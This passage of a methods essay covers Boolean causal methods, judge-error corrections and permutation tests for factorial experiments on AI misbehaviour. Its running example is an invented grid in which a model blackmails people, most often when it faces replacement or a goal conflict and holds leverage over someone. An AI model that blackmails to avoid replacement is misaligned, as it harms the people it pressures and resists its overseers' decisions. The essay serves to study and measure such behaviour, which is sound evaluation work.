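A judge that catches every case of blackmail but has a specificity of 80 percent would flag one harmless run in five. It would record a true rate of .04 as .04 + .20 × .96 = .23. Rates would rise across the grid, from .00 to .20 in cell 000 and from .70 to .76 in cell 101. At a cut-off of .80, the formula would change from G\*T\*L to T\*L, because cell 011 would now have a recorded rate of exactly .80.

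In CNA, the judge's errors raise the consistency of G\*L + T\*L from .79 to .83, because the judge labels some of the exceptions as blackmail. They also lower its coverage from .96 to .70, because the judge reports blackmail in cells where there is almost none. With both thresholds at .75, CNA no longer returns a formula. A researcher might conclude that the model has some further, unknown reason to blackmail people, when the judge's errors caused the result.

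Low sensitivity instead lowers the measured rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for customer transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge caught a fifth of the blackmail in the invented grid and raised no false alarms, the three high rates would become .14, .15 and .18. All three would fall below a cut-off of .5, so the model would look harmless. *Catching One in Five* concludes that we can learn nothing about the true rate from a near-zero rate reported by such a judge.

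If people label a sample of runs by hand, the experimenter can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the equation for θ. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the careless judge, (.232 + .80 − 1)/.80 brings the recorded rate of .232 back to .04. But the result depends heavily on the estimated specificity. If a small hand-labeled sample had given an estimate of .84, the corrected rate would be .09. An estimate of .76 would make it slightly negative, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such values to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of .20 and a specificity of .95, the denominator is .15, so each percentage point of error in the recorded rate becomes almost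 7 points in the corrected one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty about the judge, and a way to choose how many runs of each kind to label by hand.

The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every cell, which is doubtful in a scenario grid. A judge may be more likely to label an email as blackmail if it mentions an executive's secret, and the model can only mention the secret in cells with leverage. If the false alarms occurred only in those cells, cell 001 would have a recorded rate of .23, while the cells without leverage would keep their rates of .03 or less. At any cut-off between those values the formula would be L, and the judge's errors would make leverage alone look like a cause of blackmail. So the experimenter should hand-label runs from every cell, or at least from cells with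 and without each factor.

### Resampling and reporting the sweep

Intervals describe one cell at a time, but what matters is often whether the formula would survive a repetition of the experiment. To find out, the analyst can draw 100 runs at random from each cell's 100 runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. This gives a new set of rates and possibly a new formula. After several thousand repetitions, the analyst can report how often each formula came up. The invented grid would give approximately these results:

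| Cut-off | Formula from the actual rates | Share of resamples with the same formula |
|---|---|---|
| .04 | L | 31% |
| .50 | G\*L + T\*L | over 99% |
| .75 | T\*L | 46% |
| .80 | G\*T\*L | 84% |

At a cut-off of .75, another 37 percent of the resamples give G\*T\*L, 9 percent give G\*L + T\*L and 7 percent give G\*L. None of these is stable enough to publish as the result at that cut-off.

The same procedure can account for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compares reviews of scientific papers, and its bootstrap draws new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 repetitions before correcting the rate. It also resamples whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments, which allows for differences between papers. An experimenter who writes several versions of the text for each cell should resample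 the versions as well as the runs, or the result will hold only for those wordings. Resampling understates uncertainty when the observed rate is zero. Cell 000 had no blackmail in 100 runs, so every resample has none either, although the cell's Wilson interval extends to about .04.

Resampling also can't detect the artifact that independent routes produce. G\*T\*L appears in 84 percent of resamples at a cut-off of .80, and with more runs that share would approach 100 percent, because cell 111 really is the only cell with a rate above .80. So a researcher who reports the sweep also needs to report the rate and interval for every cell and, wherever the formula contains a longer combination, the rate that independent routes would predict. Here the predicted and observed rates are both .92, so a reader who sees them together can tell that the formula at .80 isn't evidence of a third cause.

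## Simulations in which the true causes are known

An analyst who gets G\*L + T\*L from real runs cannot check it against the true causes, because they are unknown. Researchers can make this check in a simulation called an inverse search trial. They choose a causal formula, generate data from it, introduce flaws into the data, and test whether the method can still recover the formula.

A researcher might invent G\*L + T\*L as the true formula, list all eight cells, and give each the outcome, 1 or 0, that the formula requires. CNA always recovers the formula from these perfect data. The researcher then deletes some cells, as if nobody had run them, and flips the outcome of some of the remaining cases. Repeating this with thousands of random formulas shows how often the method succeeds and what kind of damage makes it fail.

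### Scoring the answers

Most of these trials use three scores. The first is correctness, which CNA's developers define loosely enough that a formula only has to be a submodel of the true one. If the method returns several formulas, the trial counts as correct when at least one of them is. Completeness is the share of the true formula that the answer recovers, counting each appearance of a factor. Emptiness is the share of trials in which the method returns nothing.

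The true formula G\*L + T\*L has four factor appearances, so some possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| L | yes | .25 |
| G + T | yes | .50 |
| T\*L | yes | .50 |
| G\*L + T\*L | yes | 1 |
| G\*T\*L | no | .50 |

G\*T\*L is incorrect because it implies that the two motives work only together. Under this all-or-nothing standard, it counts as no better than a formula with five errors. The political scientist Vincent Arel-Bundock proposed a graded score, which is the share of a formula's submodels that are also submodels of the truth. G\*T\*L has seven submodels, counting itself, and five of them (G, T, L, G\*L and T\*L) are also submodels of the truth, so it would score .71.

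Baumgartner and Falk (2024), in *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models*, object that this score can be lower for a formula that contains more of the truth. In their example, the true formula is A\*b\*D\*F + a\*B\*C\*D. The answers A + C + D, A\*b + C + D and A\*b\*F + C + D all wrongly treat D as a separate cause. Each successive answer adds something true, yet the scores fall from .86 to .80 to .77 because every addition creates new submodels that repeat the mistake. Baumgartner and Falk instead list what a formula implies about single factors, combinations, alternatives and causal chains, and measure how much of this list matches the truth. On this measure, the three answers' scores rise from .92 to .94 to .95.

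Dușa wants sufficient combinations, so he counts a formula as correct only if each of its combinations is complete. By that standard, T\*L is correct, but L and G + T aren't. Baumgartner's objection that a handful of factors can't guarantee an outcome is weaker in a scenario grid, because there we can at least ask whether a combination is complete relative to the factors the experimenter varied.

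The choice of score can determine which method ranks higher. Baumgartner and Falk use a weighted average of correctness and completeness, and compare a formula that has no errors but recovers only 43 percent of the truth with one that recovers everything but adds two false causes. The first scores higher, .79 to .77, when correctness counts twice as much as completeness, and the second scores higher, .93 to .48, when completeness counts twice as much as correctness. A safety researcher who wants a list of features to investigate might well prefer the second.

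### Rare and common outcomes

De Souter and Baumgartner ran the trials most relevant to rare misbehavior. They randomly generated 1,000 true formulas from seven factors, one of which was always the outcome. Each formula had up to five alternative combinations of up to three factors. The six possible causes give 64 cells, and they removed 20 to 50 percent of these. They then repeated some of the remaining cases, for a total of up to 200, and flipped the outcome in 1 to 30 percent of all cases.

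Finally, they duplicated and deleted cases to make nine versions of each data set, with the outcome present in 10, 20, and so on up to 90 percent of cases. They kept the share of flipped outcomes the same. They then ran CNA on all 9,000 data sets at 16 pairs of thresholds between .65 and .95, and kept the formulas that did best on robustness and fit.

With standard consistency and coverage, CNA did well when about half of the cases showed the outcome. At a prevalence of .1, it returned nothing in 71 percent of trials and a correct formula in only 54 percent of the rest, or about one trial in six overall. At a prevalence of .8 or more, fewer than 75 percent of its answers were correct.

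*Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods* (De Souter, 2024) uses an example to show how consistency falls when the outcome is rare. A formula covers 90 percent of the cases with the outcome and wrongly covers 10 percent of those without it. If 500 of 1,000 cases show the outcome, the formula covers 450 of them and 50 others, for a consistency of .90. If only 100 of the 1,000 show the outcome, it covers 90 of them and 90 others, and its consistency drops to .50. The formula separates the two groups as well as before, but its consistency is now below every usual threshold.

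When the outcome is highly prevalent, high consistency is too easy to achieve. De Souter and Baumgartner imagine a survey in which 95 percent of employees describe themselves as competent. Having a surname of fewer than six letters is then "sufficient" for describing oneself as competent, with a consistency of about .95, because almost everyone with a short surname gives that answer.

### Adjusting for prevalence

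De Souter and Baumgartner tested four pairs of adjusted measures, and the best pair was prevalence-adjusted consistency with prevalence-adjusted contrapositive coverage. If X is a formula, Y is the outcome, small letters mean absence and n counts cases, the two measures are

adjusted consistency = n(X\*Y) / [n(X\*Y) + (n(Y)/n(y)) × n(X\*y)]

adjusted coverage = n(x\*y) / [n(x\*y) + (n(y)/n(Y)) × n(x\*Y)]

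The first measure is the consistency that X would have if exactly half of the cases showed the outcome. In De Souter's example, it is .90 at both prevalences. "No blackmail without X" means the same as "if X is absent, there is no blackmail", so the second measure is the share of cases without X that would lack the outcome, again if half of all cases showed it. Both measures equal .5 when X is unrelated to the outcome, however common the outcome is.

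With this pair, correctness stayed above .89 at every prevalence, and completeness stayed between .63 and .65. CNA returned no answer in 11 percent of trials at a prevalence of .1 and in 10 percent at .9. De Souter and Baumgartner also calculate an overall score, which multiplies correctness by completeness and by the square root of the share of trials with an answer. Because of the square root, an empty answer lowers the score less than a wrong one does. Averaged over all prevalences, this score rose from .46 with the standard measures to .57. Two of the other adjusted pairs reached .50, and one fell to .41.

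Users of the CNA software have had these measures since April 2025, according to University of Bergen's *Version 4.0.0 of the cna R package released on CRAN* (2025). In the invented grid, where the model blackmails in 247 of 800 runs, they give the following values:

| Expression | Consistency | Adjusted consistency | Coverage | Adjusted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | .60 | .77 | .98 | .97 |
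| G\*L | .81 | .91 | .66 | .73 |
| T\*L | .835 | .92 | .68 | .74 |
| G\*L + T\*L | .79 | .89 | .96 | .96 |

An analyst who switches to the adjusted measures also has to change the thresholds. With both thresholds at .75, leverage alone passes, so CNA returns L and never tests G\*L or T\*L. With both at .80, leverage alone fails and CNA returns G\*L + T\*L. Under the standard measures, CNA returns the conjunctions at .75 and nothing at .80.

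The adjustment matters more when misbehavior is rarer. For the model that blackmails in 30 percent of runs with leverage and a motive, and never otherwise, G\*L + T\*L has an adjusted consistency of .77, compared with .70 for leverage alone. CNA therefore finds the right formula with both thresholds at .75. The analyst still has to report the 30 percent rate next to the formula, because a reader could easily think .77 is the rate of blackmail in runs with leverage and a motive.

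The same leniency makes the adjusted measures vulnerable to flukes. Suppose the model blackmails in just one of the 800 runs, and that run happens to be in cell 111. The adjusted consistency of G\*T\*L is 1 / (1 + 99/799) = .89, compared with a standard consistency of .01, and its adjusted coverage is 1. With both thresholds at .85, CNA would return G\*T\*L as the formula for blackmail. An analyst therefore needs some way to check that there is a pattern to explain before using the adjusted measures on rare misbehavior.

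### Comparison with logic regression

Logic regression includes such a check. Geneticists use it to find combinations of gene variants that predict a disease. Ordinary regression gives a weight to each factor, whereas logic regression gives a weight to a whole Boolean expression and searches for the expression that fits best. In its simplest form, the model is

expected outcome = β₀ + β₁ × E

where E is 1 if the expression is true and 0 if it is false. For the invented grid, the best expression is G\*L + T\*L, and the equation is

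blackmail rate = .02 + .77 × E

so the rate is .02 when the expression is false and .79 when it is true. This is an attractive way to handle an outcome that is a rate, because the expression doesn't have to guarantee the outcome. For the model that blackmails in 30 percent of the dangerous runs, the equation would be 0 + .30 × E, with the same expression.

The search starts with an empty expression and repeatedly adds, deletes or replaces a factor or an operator at random. It always accepts a change that keeps or improves the fit. Early on, it also accepts many changes that worsen the fit, so that it doesn't get stuck on an expression that no small change can improve. A penalty on length discourages overfitting.

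A permutation test checks for a pattern by shuffling the outcomes among the cases many times and searching for the best expression each time. If the shuffled data often give an equally good fit, the analyst shouldn't trust the original result. In the example with a single blackmail run, every shuffle puts the blackmail outcome in some cell, and some combination of three factors describes that cell just as well as G\*T\*L describes cell 111, so the test would reject the formula.

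Baumgartner and Falk, in *Configurational Causal Modeling and Logic Regression*, compared this method with CNA. Logic regression aims at prediction, and its expressions can contain redundant parts, so they first shortened its results into formulas that can be read causally. They generated 1,000 true formulas with up to nine factor appearances, using seven possible causes and one outcome. After removing up to half of the cells, they drew samples of 60, 200 and 1,000 cases, and replaced 5, 15, 25 or 35 percent of each sample with cases that contradict the true formula. This gave 12,000 data sets, and the averages over all of them were:

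| | CNA | Logic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a false claim, including empty answers | 82% | 86% |
| Trials with a correct formula | 75% | 64% |
| Share of the true formula recovered | 44% | 39% |
| Formulas returned per data set | 5.4 | 0.78 |

CNA's lead in correct formulas is partly due to its longer lists, since only one formula on the list has to be correct. The score therefore overstates how useful a list is to an analyst who has five candidates and no way to choose between them. But CNA's formulas were also longer on average, which gave them more ways to be wrong.

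Noise also had a large effect, which the averages obscure. When noise was low, CNA found a correct formula in at least 90 percent of trials, but at 35 percent noise it did so in only 34 percent. At that noise level, it made false claims in more than half of the trials with small and medium samples. Logic regression mostly returned nothing for small, noisy samples, which was usually the right result. Baumgartner and Falk conclude that CNA needs something like the permutation test.

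Which method did better also depended on sample size. With 60 cases, CNA recovered 36 percent of the true formula and logic regression 17 percent. With 1,000 cases, CNA recovered 50 percent and logic regression 59 percent. A complete scenario grid usually has at least several hundred runs, and many of its rates may be far from 0 and 1, so it resembles the conditions in which logic regression did better.

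An analyst can run both methods on a scenario grid in seconds, and because they search in such different ways, they are less likely to make the same mistake. The two methods returned an identical result in about a quarter of the trials, and these shared results included a correct formula 89 percent of the time. In 70 percent of the trials, a formula from one method was a submodel of a formula from the other, and the shorter formula was correct 92 percent of the time.

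### Choosing by robustness or by fit

In both sets of trials, CNA used Parkkinen and Baumgartner's robustness scores, which are higher for formulas that share causal claims with the results obtained at other thresholds. Baumgartner and Falk demonstrate the scoring on 45 simulated cases whose true formula is A\*e + C\*d. Fit here is consistency multiplied by coverage.

| Formula | Fit | Robustness |
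|---|---|---|
| A\*e | .64 | 1 |
| A\*e + C\*d | .80 | .76 |
| A\*e + C\*d + c\*D\*e | .83 | .71 |

Choosing by fit alone would select the third formula, which includes a false cause, while choosing by robustness alone would select the first, which is correct but omits half of the true formula. Baumgartner and Falk weigh both scores and reject the third formula because it is longer and less robust but fits only slightly better. They do not choose between the other two. Logic regression had similar trouble with these data. Without its penalty, only 6 of 100 searches returned the true formula. With the penalty and the permutation test, all 100 returned A\*e.

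Robustness scoring also helps with the thresholds for the adjusted measures, since an analyst who doesn't know the true formula can't know that .80 is better than .75. We can analyze the invented grid with the adjusted measures at all 49 pairs of thresholds from .70 to 1, in steps of .05. CNA then returns L for 12 pairs, G\*L + T\*L for 10, and G\*L and T\*L as separate formulas for three more. L and G\*L + T\*L tie for the highest robustness, because L is a submodel of all the others and all the others are submodels of G\*L + T\*L. Fit breaks the tie, since it is .85 for G\*L + T\*L and .75 for L.

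These examples don't show how much robustness scoring improves CNA in general. The two large simulations can't show this either, because every CNA analysis in them used robustness scoring, with no simpler rule for comparison.

### From flipped outcomes to real rates

In the simulations, each case has a true outcome that noise may flip. If noise flips 15 percent of outcomes at random, the outcome rate is about .85 in every cell that the formula covers and .15 in every other cell. A language model's outcome rates differ from cell to cell, and rates between 0 and 1 aren't the result of errors.

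The low-prevalence trials come closer to rare misbehavior than this suggests. At a prevalence of .1, with outcomes wrong for 15 percent of the cases with the outcome and 15 percent of those without it, the outcome rate is about .39 in the covered cells and .02 in the others. The adjusted measures succeeded in those trials, which is reasonable evidence that they can find conjunctive causes that lead to misbehavior less than half of the time.

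However, random flipping doesn't raise a cell's rate when two combinations cover it instead of one. None of these trials therefore tests whether a method would mistake two independent routes for one joint cause, as QCA does in the invented grid at a cut-off of .80. They also don't test systematic errors, such as a judge that raises false alarms only when the scenario includes leverage. Baumgartner and Falk warn that biased noise tends to create stronger false patterns than random noise, so the methods would probably do worse on data from such a judge.

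In other respects, the simulations are harder than a scenario grid. De Souter and Baumgartner removed at least a fifth of the cells and started from at most 200 cases, whereas a complete grid of 64 cells with 100 runs each has 6,400 runs. So many runs give quite precise rates for each cell and average out most of what the simulations treat as noise.

We can roughly estimate CNA's performance with unequal rates by imagining many repetitions of the invented experiment, each with 100 new runs per cell. With standard measures and both thresholds at .75, CNA would return nothing in about 4 percent of repetitions, because the consistency of G\*L + T\*L would fall below .75 by chance. With the adjusted measures and both thresholds at .80, it would recover the formula in more than 99 percent. But this experiment tests only one formula, with a wide gap between high and low rates. A proper test would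 generate many formulas, give each combination its own rate, let the effects of independent routes add up, and include some cells with intermediate rates.

An independent simulation would also help, because Baumgartner, who introduced CNA and helps develop its software, is an author of both large simulations and of the robustness scoring. The trials generate data only from the kind of formula that CNA looks for, and they count a short, incomplete formula as correct. Baumgartner's papers report the conditions in which CNA fails, including its many false findings in noisy data, and the code is public. This concern also applies less to the comparisons between measures within CNA than to the comparison with logic regression, because the choice of formulas benefits every version of CNA equally.

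## Tests on random data and on published studies

The simulations above always had a true formula to find. Critics of QCA have also added factors that can't matter and counted how often these appear in the result. Others have repeated published analyses with small changes to the data or the thresholds. Most of this work concerns QCA rather than CNA, and the data sets are much smaller than a scenario grid.

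### Adding a factor that can't matter

Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, reanalyzed three published studies that used fuzzy-set QCA to try to explain welfare spending in South Korea, rapid trade liberalization in Latin America, and European governments' support for a common foreign policy. Krogslund and colleagues added a factor made of random numbers to each data set, then repeated the analysis with many random factors and thresholds. The random factor appeared in 75 percent of the results for South Korea, 99 percent for Latin America and 100 percent for Europe.

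Missing combinations probably explain much of this. The Latin American study has 61 cases and seven factors, so adding a random factor raises the number of possible combinations from 128 to 256. QCA's complex solution can drop a factor from a combination only if the data also contain a combination that differs in that factor alone. With so few cases, most combinations have no such partner. A useless factor can then stay in the formula because the combination needed to rule it out is missing.

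The thresholds also matter. Krogslund and colleagues drew them at random from the whole range between 0 and 1. Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa (2016), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, object to thresholds below .5, because a combination can then count as sufficient even if most of its cases lack the outcome. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, also tested QCA on random data and found that reasonable thresholds reduce the number of spurious results. But low thresholds can't fully explain the spurious results, since the random factor appeared in every formula for Europe, including those from strict thresholds.

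We can try the same test on the invented grid. Suppose the experimenter adds a company logo that has no effect on the model. Each of the eight cells splits into a pair, one with the logo and one without. The two cells in a pair have the same true blackmail rate, and each has 100 runs. The logo enters QCA's formula whenever the two cells of any pair fall on different sides of the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Share of experiments in which the logo enters the formula |
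|---|---|
| .50 | almost none |
| .75 | about 63% |
| .80 | about 28% |

So even a complete grid with 1,600 runs can still produce false causes if the cut-off is close to a cell's true rate. CNA with both thresholds at .75 would almost always leave the logo out, because G\*L and T\*L pass without it.

Lucas and Szatrowski (2014), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, had earlier argued that QCA routinely includes irrelevant factors. They called the method "a nonanalytic means to identify asymmetric causal illusions". Rohlfing quotes this phrase in a blog post and also mentions a notorious mistake in their first simulation. Krogslund and colleagues provide better evidence because they repeated their test thousands of times, and a simulation with a single data set can't show how often a method fails.

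### Moving the thresholds

Krogslund and colleagues also varied the settings without adding anything to the data. They reproduced the main result of the Latin American study with a consistency threshold of .75, but raising the threshold to .77 added weak economic growth to the formula. Across all the settings, that study's data produced 52 different results. The South Korean data, with only three factors, produced nine. For Europe, the result changed with about every .06 change in the threshold, even when thresholds were high.

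Calibration had a similar effect in some of the studies. For South Korea, the number of possible results more than doubled when the cross-over points were moved by up to 2.5 percent. The Latin American results were much more stable under such changes as long as the consistency threshold was above .5.

Skaaning had found little sensitivity in an earlier study, *Assessing the Robustness of Crisp-set and Fuzzy-set QCA Results* (2011). Krogslund and colleagues reply that Skaaning tried only a few values, too far apart to show the effect of small changes.

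Rohlfing and Schneider (2014) defend QCA, arguing that its critics either misread the method or blame it for flaws in how people currently use it. A careful analyst would look for a gap in the consistency scores before choosing a threshold, and would distrust a formula that changes between thresholds of .75 and .77. That is good advice, but it helps only if the data have a gap and readers can see the results at other thresholds. Krogslund and colleagues, who don't call for abandoning QCA, ask researchers to publish the results for many settings before using their knowledge of the cases to justify a choice.

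An experiment removes some of this uncertainty, because most of its factors are crisp and need no cross-over point. With 100 runs in every cell, the frequency threshold can take any value up to 100 without changing the formula. But in the invented grid, raising the cut-off from .75 to .77 still changes the formula from T\*L to G\*T\*L, so experimenters, like political scientists, need to report the sweep.

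### Changing one or two cases

Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, examined what happens when the data contain errors. The data set covers 16 rich democracies and four possible causes of a generous welfare state: a strong left party (P), strong unions (U), a corporatist industrial system (C) and a socially and culturally homogeneous population (S). The complex solution is P\*U\*C + U\*C\*S. Hug removed each country and each pair of countries in turn, then repeated the test, flipping their outcomes instead of removing them.

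| Change | Number of analyses | Analyses with the same formula |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one country | 16 | 14 |
| Remove two countries | 120 | 91 |
| Flip one outcome | 16 | 12 at a cut-off of .75, 7 above .8 |
| Flip two outcomes | 120 | 56 at a cut-off of .75, 21 above .8 |

(For two flipped outcomes, Hug's text says that just under 40 percent of the formulas stayed the same, while the table in the article gives 17.5 percent. The figures for a cut-off of .75 follow from the analysis by Thiem and colleagues, and 21 out of 120 matches Hug's table.)

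At a cut-off of .75, a single error changes the formula only if it affects Ireland, Belgium, Japan or New Zealand. Each of these countries is the only one with its combination of factors, so one wrong code changes a whole row of the truth table. Errors of this size are realistic, since Hug cites a survey in which about 10 percent of respondents gave wrong answers about whether they had changed jobs.

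Thiem and colleagues reply that Hug and the other critics count a formula as different even when it is compatible with the original. For example, removing Ireland leaves P\*U\*C, which is incomplete but makes no new causal claim. The simulations used the same submodel standard, which Baumgartner and Falk credit to Baumgartner and Thiem. If we apply it to Hug's results, 119 of the 120 formulas found after removing two countries are compatible with the original, the exception being P\*U\*C\*S.

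The reply works less well for flipped outcomes. Of the four single errors that change the formula at a cut-off of .75, two remove a combination and two add a false one. For example, if Japan's outcome is flipped, the formula implies that a homogeneous population leads to a generous welfare state when the other three factors are absent.

Thiem and colleagues also question the assumption that exactly one or two outcomes are wrong, and instead give each country an independent chance of error. The complex solution changes only if some combination's code changes, so they multiply together each combination's probability of keeping its code. With a 10 percent chance of error per country and a cut-off of .8, the solution has a .58 probability of staying the same.

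We can use the same calculation for the invented grid. With only one run per cell, QCA would find G\*L + T\*L only if every cell happened to show its more common result. The probability of that is

.70 × .75 × .92 × .96 × .97 × .98 × .99 × 1.00 = .44

With 100 runs per cell and a cut-off of .5, it is above .99. Random mistakes by the judge would do little harm at that cut-off. If the judge mislabeled one run in eight, the same share as two countries out of 16, the three high rates would become about .65, .69 and .82, and no other rate would exceed .16.

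Arel-Bundock, who proposed the graded score for correctness, argues in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that QCA often needs large data sets to find even a simple causal structure, but that large data sets are harder to keep free of the errors to which QCA is sensitive. An experimenter can get more data by paying for more runs, but keeping the data free of errors is still hard, because nobody can read 100,000 transcripts by hand and more runs don't correct an automated judge's systematic errors.

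### Shuffling the cells

*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller, 2015) adapts a permutation test to estimate how likely it is that chance produced a particular result, which none of the tests above does. Like the test in logic regression, it compares the original result with results from shuffled outcomes, but it also corrects for the number of combinations that QCA tests. Braumoeller applied it to a study of protest movements in the Arab Spring and found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

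The simplest version for a scenario grid is to shuffle the cells' codes, minimize the truth table again, and count how often the new formula is at least as simple as the original and fits at least as well. At a cut-off of .5, the invented grid has three cells coded 1 and five coded 0. There are 8 × 7 × 6 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56 ways to arrange them, so we can check them all.

| Position of the three 1s | Arrangements | Example of a formula |
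|---|---|---|
| One cell differs from each of the others in a single factor | 24 | G\*L + T\*L |
| Only two of the cells differ in a single factor | 24 | G\*L + g\*T\*l |
| No two cells differ in a single factor | 8 | G\*t\*l + g\*T\*l + g\*t\*L |

All 56 formulas fit their truth tables perfectly, so only simplicity distinguishes them. A formula as simple as G\*L + T\*L appears in 24 of the 56 arrangements, or 43 percent. This test therefore gives no evidence of a pattern in the grid.

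A more specific prediction helps a little. If the researcher had predicted two pairs of features that each need to be present, 3 of the 56 arrangements would match, or 5.4 percent. If they had predicted G\*L + T\*L exactly, only one would match, giving a p-value of 1/56 = .018, the lowest possible for any test that shuffles these eight codes. Without a prediction, even the simplest formula, a single factor, wouldn't reach the usual .05, because 6 of the 70 arrangements with four cells coded 1 (8.6 percent) reduce to a single factor.

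A larger grid can produce a lower p-value. If we include the irrelevant logo as a fourth factor, six of the 16 cells get a 1 at a cut-off of .5. There are 8,008 ways to arrange them, and only 96 give a formula as simple as G\*L + T\*L, so the p-value falls to .012. Adding a factor that has no effect can therefore strengthen the evidence for the others, because the same simple formula is less likely to arise by chance.

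### Shuffling the runs

Shuffling cells is a weak test because it treats the 100 runs in each cell as one observation. We can instead shuffle the 247 cases of blackmail among all 800 runs and recalculate the rates. Most cells would then have a rate between .22 and .40, and with a cut-off of .5, almost no shuffle would produce any cell coded 1. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the original rates.

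This result rules out only the possibility that none of the factors matters. We would get an equally clear result if leverage alone caused the blackmail. To test whether goal conflict makes a difference when there is leverage, we should shuffle only the runs in cells 001 and 101. The model blackmailed in 4 runs of the first and 70 of the second. Shuffling would usually put about 37 in each and would almost never produce a split this uneven. Comparing cells 100 and 101 in the same way tests whether goal conflict needs leverage to cause blackmail.

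A researcher who tests many combinations has to allow for some looking impressive by chance. Braumoeller's function for fuzzy sets, *fsQCApermTest*, uses 10,000 shuffles by default and then applies the Holm correction, usually counting each truth-table row as one test. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. The lowest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can support is about .0001, and with ten factors, which give 1,024 rows, the correction raises it to about .10. An experimenter with a grid that large would need more shuffles, or could use the binomial tests for yes-or-no data in Braumoeller's package *QCAfalsePositive*.

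The correction also makes it easier to miss real causes. Suppose that in a grid of 64 cells, one combination raises the rate of misbehavior from .02 to .10. Without a correction, 6 cases of misbehavior in 100 runs give a p-value below .05, and the detection rate is 94 percent. Dividing .05 by 64 raises the requirement to 9 cases and lowers the detection rate to 68 percent. A safety researcher may prefer to accept more false alarms at first and then rerun the suspicious cells.

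If the experimenter writes several versions of the text for each cell, the test should shuffle whole versions, just as resampling should draw whole versions. With three versions per cell, a comparison of two cells has 20 possible arrangements, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is .05. With five versions per cell, there are 252 arrangements and the lowest p-value is .004.

### Repeating the experiment

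An experimenter can run the whole grid again, preferably with new versions of the text, which is impossible with historical events such as the Arab Spring. The second experiment then tests the formula from the first as a prediction. Because it tests only that formula, the analyst doesn't need to correct for all the others that the first analysis might have found.

A replication would often show that the logo is irrelevant. At a cut-off of .75, an unlucky first experiment might suggest that the threat and leverage lead to blackmail only when the logo is present. That pattern would recur in the same two cells in only about a quarter of replications. At a cut-off of .5, it would almost never appear even in a single experiment, so replication is no substitute for a sensible cut-off.

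Random assignment also makes confounding much less of a concern than it is in the published studies. In data on 15 European countries, an irrelevant factor can easily correlate with a real cause by chance. In a complete grid, the logo is present in exactly half of the cells with leverage and half of those without it.

The choice of factors is as much of a problem in experiments as elsewhere. A researcher with ten factors can pick three of them in 120 ways, and might publish whichever choice gives the neatest formula. A permutation test accounts for this only if the researcher repeats the whole search on the shuffled data, including every set of factors and every cut-off tried. Splitting the data is usually easier. The researcher can use 50 runs from each cell to choose the factors and the cut-off, write down the formula, and test it on the other 50. For the invented grid at a cut-off of .5,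 the second half would give G\*L + T\*L again more than 99 percent of the time.

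## Regression and Boolean formulas on the same grid

Advocates of Boolean methods often argue that regression misses conjunctive causes because it gives each factor its own weight. Baumgartner and Falk use the earlier example of "flow", which people experience when skill and challenge are both high or both low. Neither factor correlates with flow on its own, so a regression with one weight per factor sets both weights to zero and predicts a 50 percent chance of flow for everyone.

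One more term solves the problem. If S (skill) and C (challenge) are 1 when high and 0 when low, then

flow = 1 − S − C + 2 × S × C

The product S × C is an interaction term, and adding it makes the equation correct for all four combinations. Baumgartner and Falk accept that analysts can add such terms. They object that the calculations become too complex with more than two or three factors, and that the products correlate with the factors they contain, which makes the weights unstable.

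The objection about correlation matters little in a complete grid. In the invented blackmail grid, goal conflict (G) has a correlation of .58 with the product of goal conflict and leverage (L) when both factors are coded as 1 and 0. If they are coded as +1 and −1 instead, every pair of terms has a correlation of exactly zero.

The number of coefficients is a more serious problem. A full regression on ten factors has 1,024 of them, including 45 for pairs and 120 for triples. The experimenter can estimate them all, but about 50 would pass the usual .05 significance test even if no factor had any effect. Leaving out the interactions avoids this, but then the analyst can no longer find anything like flow.

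Interaction terms are also less useful in an incomplete grid. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) ran a 16-episode fractional factorial experiment on a tool-using agent. Their design could not separate some effects from interactions, so they treat the differences they found as descriptive only.

### The invented grid as an equation

The average effects are 59 percentage points for leverage, 24 for the threat of replacement (T), and 21 for the goal conflict. A regression with only these three effects accounts for 79 percent of the variation between cells, but many of its predictions are badly wrong.

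| Cell (G, T, L) | Actual rate | Prediction from the three average effects |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | .00 | −.21 |
| 100 | .01 | .00 |
| 010 | .02 | .03 |
| 110 | .03 | .24 |
| 001 | .04 | .38 |
| 101 | .70 | .59 |
| 011 | .75 | .62 |
| 111 | .92 | .83 |

This equation predicts blackmail in 38 percent of runs with leverage alone, but the actual rate is 4 percent. A good overall fit therefore doesn't show that the factors work separately.

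A saturated model has as many coefficients as there are cells, so it reproduces every rate exactly. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, it is

rate = .00 + .01G + .02T + .04L + .65(G×L) + .69(T×L) + .00(G×T) − .49(G×T×L)

The two large positive terms are the same two pairs that QCA and CNA find. The goal conflict's own coefficient is only .01 because, in this equation, it measures the goal conflict's effect when the other two factors are absent. The goal conflict's average effect is .21, so a reader who sees only the .01 might wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

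The negative three-way term may look as if the two motives interfere with each other. In fact it is how arithmetic expresses "or". If a model always blackmailed under G\*L + T\*L and never otherwise, its rate would be

G×L + T×L − G×T×L

because adding the two pairs counts cell 111 twice, and the last term subtracts the extra count. The term is −.49 in the invented grid because each pair produces blackmail only part of the time. Two independent routes would give the same value.

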